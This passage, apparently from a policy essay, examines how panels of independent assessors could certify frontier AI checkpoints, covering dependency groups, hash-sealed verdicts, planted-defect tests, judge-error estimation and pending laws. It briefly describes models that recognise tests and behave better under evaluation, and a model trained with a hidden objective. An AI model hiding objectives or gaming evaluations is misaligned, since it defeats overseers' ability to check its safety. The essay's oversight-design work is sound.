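| 2 of 3 groups | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All 3 groups | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three groups is better than 3 of 5 in every column. It certifies slightly more unsafe checkpoints than 4 of 5 but refuses about a quarter as many safe ones, and the vendor can no longer block every certificate. Requiring all three groups gives the best protection against false certificates, but B or E alone can then block any certificate through corruption, a mistake or a missed deadline.

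Each group should decide its vote by a majority of its members. If one signature from A, C or D were enough, the developer could rely on whichever was most lenient. If the three assessors' mistakes ever became independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them would pass an unsafe checkpoint, but only a 2.8% chance that at least two would.

A group needs at least three members to outvote a bad one. With two members, either can block approval if both must sign, and either can approve alone if one signature is enough. Three groups of three would take nine organisations, and few are qualified. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute would form one group for any claim that depends on their shared test framework, Inspect. Of the six private assessors now working with Anthropic or OpenAI, only SecureBio specialises in biological risk. A panel starting today would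 have to accept some single-member groups, and the two-of-three rule suits such a panel because no single group can block approval.

All the notaries would still depend on the developer, and grouping them cannot fix this because they would all fall into the developer's group. The panel could instead require at least one group to get its main evidence from outside the developer's systems. That group might test weights it holds itself, or buy replies through an ordinary customer account and require proof of which weights produced them.

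### Different methods and sealed verdicts

Once two notaries have run the same test, a third usually adds more by running a different kind of check, such as examining the model's internal activity or reading the monitoring records from its training. A model that recognises when it is being tested might fool the first two notaries and still leave traces in those records.

For a broad safety claim, the panel could let a majority decide within each method and require every method to pass, so that notaries using other methods could not outvote the one whose method reveals a danger. The panel would then refuse more checkpoints that are safe, as the last row of the table shows. Disagreements would also be harder to interpret, because two methods can measure different things without either being wrong.

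Notaries should also reach their verdicts before they learn each other's. Suppose A announces first, and each of the others copies A half the time and judges independently otherwise. Every notary still wrongly passes 10% of unsafe checkpoints, but the chance of a false 3-of-5 certificate rises from 0.86% to 7.6%. The dependency table would not show this problem, because no supplier or funder connects the notaries in this example.

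Notaries can use hashes to commit to their verdicts before seeing one another's. Each notary writes down its verdict and reasons, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the whole text in a transparency log. When all the hashes are in, the notaries publish the texts, and anyone can check that they match. The random number is needed because anyone could uncover a bare verdict by hashing "pass" and "refuse" and seeing which result matched. A notary that never publishes its text should count as having refused. Otherwise, it could withdraw an awkward verdict after seeing the others.

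The notaries should then confer, because one of them may have found a fault that the others can confirm in an hour. Any notary that changes its verdict publishes the new one beside the old, so readers can see how much of a unanimous result existed before the discussion. If a notary still refuses to attest, its dissent and reasons stay on record.

The same record helps when someone later discovers a fault in a shared tool. If each signature lists the tools and versions behind it, readers' software can discard every signature that relied on the faulty tool and recount. If the vendor's program turned out to be wrong, a certificate from all three groups would remain valid under the two-of-three rule because B and E would still count, while a certificate from only {A, C, D} and B would lapse because only B's vote would remain.

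Suspending a certificate should take fewer votes than issuing one, because a needless suspension interrupts the developer's business for some days, while a missed danger could do much more harm. One group could suspend a certificate for two weeks, but only a full quorum could withdraw it permanently. To stop a corrupt group from renewing the suspension forever, the panel could allow each group one suspension per checkpoint unless the group presents new evidence.

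### Checkpoints with planted defects

None of these measures shows how often the notaries fail together. The most direct way to find out is to give them checkpoints with known defects. An organiser trains models with hidden faults, mixes them with ordinary submissions and clean copies, and records which notaries pass each model. Airports test their screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags.

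In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One model and four teams are too few to establish an error rate, but the exercise showed that such tests are possible and that access can matter a great deal.

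Estimating a useful error rate takes many more planted checkpoints. If a panel refuses all of the first 29, we can be 95% confident that it certifies fewer than 10% of checkpoints like these. To show a rate below 2%, it would have to refuse about 150 in a row. Fully assessing that many frontier models is not feasible, so most of the planted checkpoints would have to be small models or cheap variants of one large model, and the notaries would have to use shortened versions of their tests.

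The results would also show which notaries make the same errors. Two notaries that wrongly pass mostly the same planted checkpoints belong in the same group, even if the dependency table lists no shared dependencies.

The organiser can plant only faults that it has thought of and knows how to create, and real dangers may be harder to find. Notaries might also recognise a planted checkpoint and examine it with unusual care, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The organiser also becomes a shared dependency, because anyone who steals its answer key can make a careless or corrupt notary look excellent.

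### Estimating shared error without the right answers

AI graders score thousands of replies that have no agreed answer. Afrin and Shihab showed that finding an error all the graders share takes outside reference points, such as ratings by human experts. But the experts may have some of the same biases. For example, both people and models might give too much credit to a confident tone.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, offers a method that allows for this. In its model, a judge's score is the true quality of the reply, plus an error common to all the judges, plus noise of its own. A reference score is the true quality plus some proportion of the common error, plus its own noise. The method uses covariances, which measure how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. K is the covariance between two judges, M₁ and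 M₂ are the covariances between the judges and each of two references, and P is the covariance between the references. The variance of true quality is then

(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose K is 10, M₁ is 7, M₂ is 8 and P is 6.5. The formula gives (65 − 56) / (16.5 − 15), which is 6. Of the 10 units of agreement between the judges, 6 come from the quality of the replies and 4 from their common error. An analyst who assumed that the first reference was free of the common error would have estimated that error at 3.

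The formula fails if a reference contains all of the shared error, because the reference is then no different from another judge. It also assumes that the judges and references share only one error. Nobody can fully verify this, so Sunkavalli first tests for signs that the assumption is wrong. Both real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, failed this test. The method has worked in simulations, but nobody has yet validly applied it to a real panel.

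If every judge uses the same prompt template, the template can cause an error that no comparison within the panel can isolate. If the judges score in steps, such as 1 to 5, the method also needs at least three references that score on a continuous scale. A panel might use the method to check its graders, but planted defects work better for pass-or-fail verdicts on whole checkpoints.

The method's practice of measuring K only between judges from different model families is easy to borrow. It removes errors specific to one family, and comparing the result with K within a family shows how large those errors are.

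### Who appoints and pays the notaries

The best experimental evidence on appointing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to submit pollution audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of an alternative. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which entered the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations.

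The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
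- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the figure from back-checks was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

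AI developers also choose their assessors, and some pay them. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for signatures. In the earlier example with ten assessors to choose from, it would bring the chance of a false certificate back down from 7.0% to 0.86%. Paying assessors from a central pool, funded by a levy on developers, would remove the kind of dependence on a client that Accenture had. Assessors would still depend on developers for access, however. Auditors in Gujarat had no such dependence, because they needed only to reach the chimney with an instrument.

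The small number of assessors also makes random assignment difficult. It works well with dozens of interchangeable assessors, but a draw from six specialists may pick one who knows nothing about the danger in question. It would make more sense to draw one assessor at random from those in each group who are qualified to assess the claim.

A second organisation can back-check some AI claims by recomputing a hash, rerunning a scored test or regrading a sample of transcripts. It cannot measure whether a model is safe enough in the way an instrument measures smoke, so back-checking a judgement would require a planted checkpoint. An accuracy bonus for judgements would require one too, because the pool can pay for the right answer only if that answer is known beforehand.

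The auditors in the Gujarat trial were misreporting something they could have measured correctly, whereas shared mistakes are what weakens a panel of AI assessors most. Better incentives gave the auditors a reason to stop misreporting, but would not have helped honest auditors who all used the same faulty instrument. Random assignment and central payment therefore protect a panel well against bias and bribery, but it still needs groups and varied methods to protect it against shared mistakes.

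### One assessor with deep access, or evidence for everyone

Several shallow assessments may be a poorer use of scarce experts than one deep assessment. Five organisations that each spend two weeks querying a model will learn many of the same things, while one that spends ten weeks inside the company can read training records, question staff and follow up what it finds. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden objective supports this, since the team with the least access was the one that failed.

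One good assessor can also wrongly pass fewer unsafe checkpoints than a panel of five mediocre ones. Suppose deep access lets the single assessor wrongly pass only 2% of unsafe checkpoints. The earlier 3-of-5 panel, in which one fault misleads every member on 2% of unsafe checkpoints, wrongly passes 2.5%.

That comparison leaves out corruption. If an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing any given assessor, the single assessor's risk rises to 3.0% and the panel's only to 2.6%. With these figures, the panel is safer once the chance of capture exceeds about 0.6%. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely capture is, and nobody has a good estimate. Capture can also happen without a crime, because an assessor that works inside a company for years may come to see things as the company does.

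A government body, with public money and legal powers, could be the deep assessor, but it may have its own ties. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Tech Policy Press accepts that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but denies that they are independent of industry influence. The Cato Institute (2026) objected in August that the White House would not publish the reasoning behind its evaluations of frontier models, so outside scholars could not check the process or the evaluators' competence.

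Cato's objection suggests another alternative, publishing the evidence so that anyone can check it. This has worked without a quorum, as when Liu found the grading errors on AI leaderboards in public records. But nobody is required to read public evidence, and the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for up to 18 months. Some evidence also has to stay confidential, such as instructions for making weapons.

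A panel can combine these approaches. One assessor with deep access would investigate each claim and hand its raw records to notaries in other groups, who would recheck a sample and sign only for what they had rechecked. The certificate should distinguish the investigator's signature from the notaries' signatures. Everything that can safely be public would go in the log. A captured investigator would then have to fabricate records good enough to pass a recheck by people it did not choose. The notaries would still miss anything the investigator failed to record.

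### What laws and proposals require

Some authority would have to make a quorum compulsory, since a developer that expected a refusal could otherwise choose not to apply. By early December 2026, governments and companies had produced several proposals and voluntary commitments on outside assessment, but as publicly described, none of them makes a model's approval depend on several assessors agreeing.

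The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary accord. In September, the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they added dates. Each company is to hire "an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can comply by hiring just one auditor. Because so few firms are qualified, several companies might also hire the same one, and its mistakes would then affect much of the industry.

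Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they assign the testing differently:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, introduced in July, made duties such as independent audits depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
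- The MONITOR Act also relies on verification organisations, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. That is close to the single deep assessor. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so not before mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once.

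The MONITOR Act would probably be the easiest to turn into a quorum. A regulator that already approves each release could require reports from two verification organisations in different groups and choose them itself instead of letting the developer choose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing separately from embedded evaluators, so a company would face two kinds of outside scrutiny. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies "and/or" organisations they license would do the testing, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model, but the plan includes no rule for cases where a tester and an embedded evaluator disagree.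 In September, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits, but its letter, published by ARI (2026), does not propose a number of auditors.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the accord in one respect. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception allows for the shortage of assessors.

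AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Such a disclosure could still supply part of a dependency table if it named the evaluators and their tools.

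Bodies other than governments could also impose a quorum. Browser makers can refuse to accept certificates, which let them force certificate authorities to check websites from several places. Cloud companies, insurers and government purchasers have similar power over AI developers, and could decline any model that lacked signatures from at least two separate groups.
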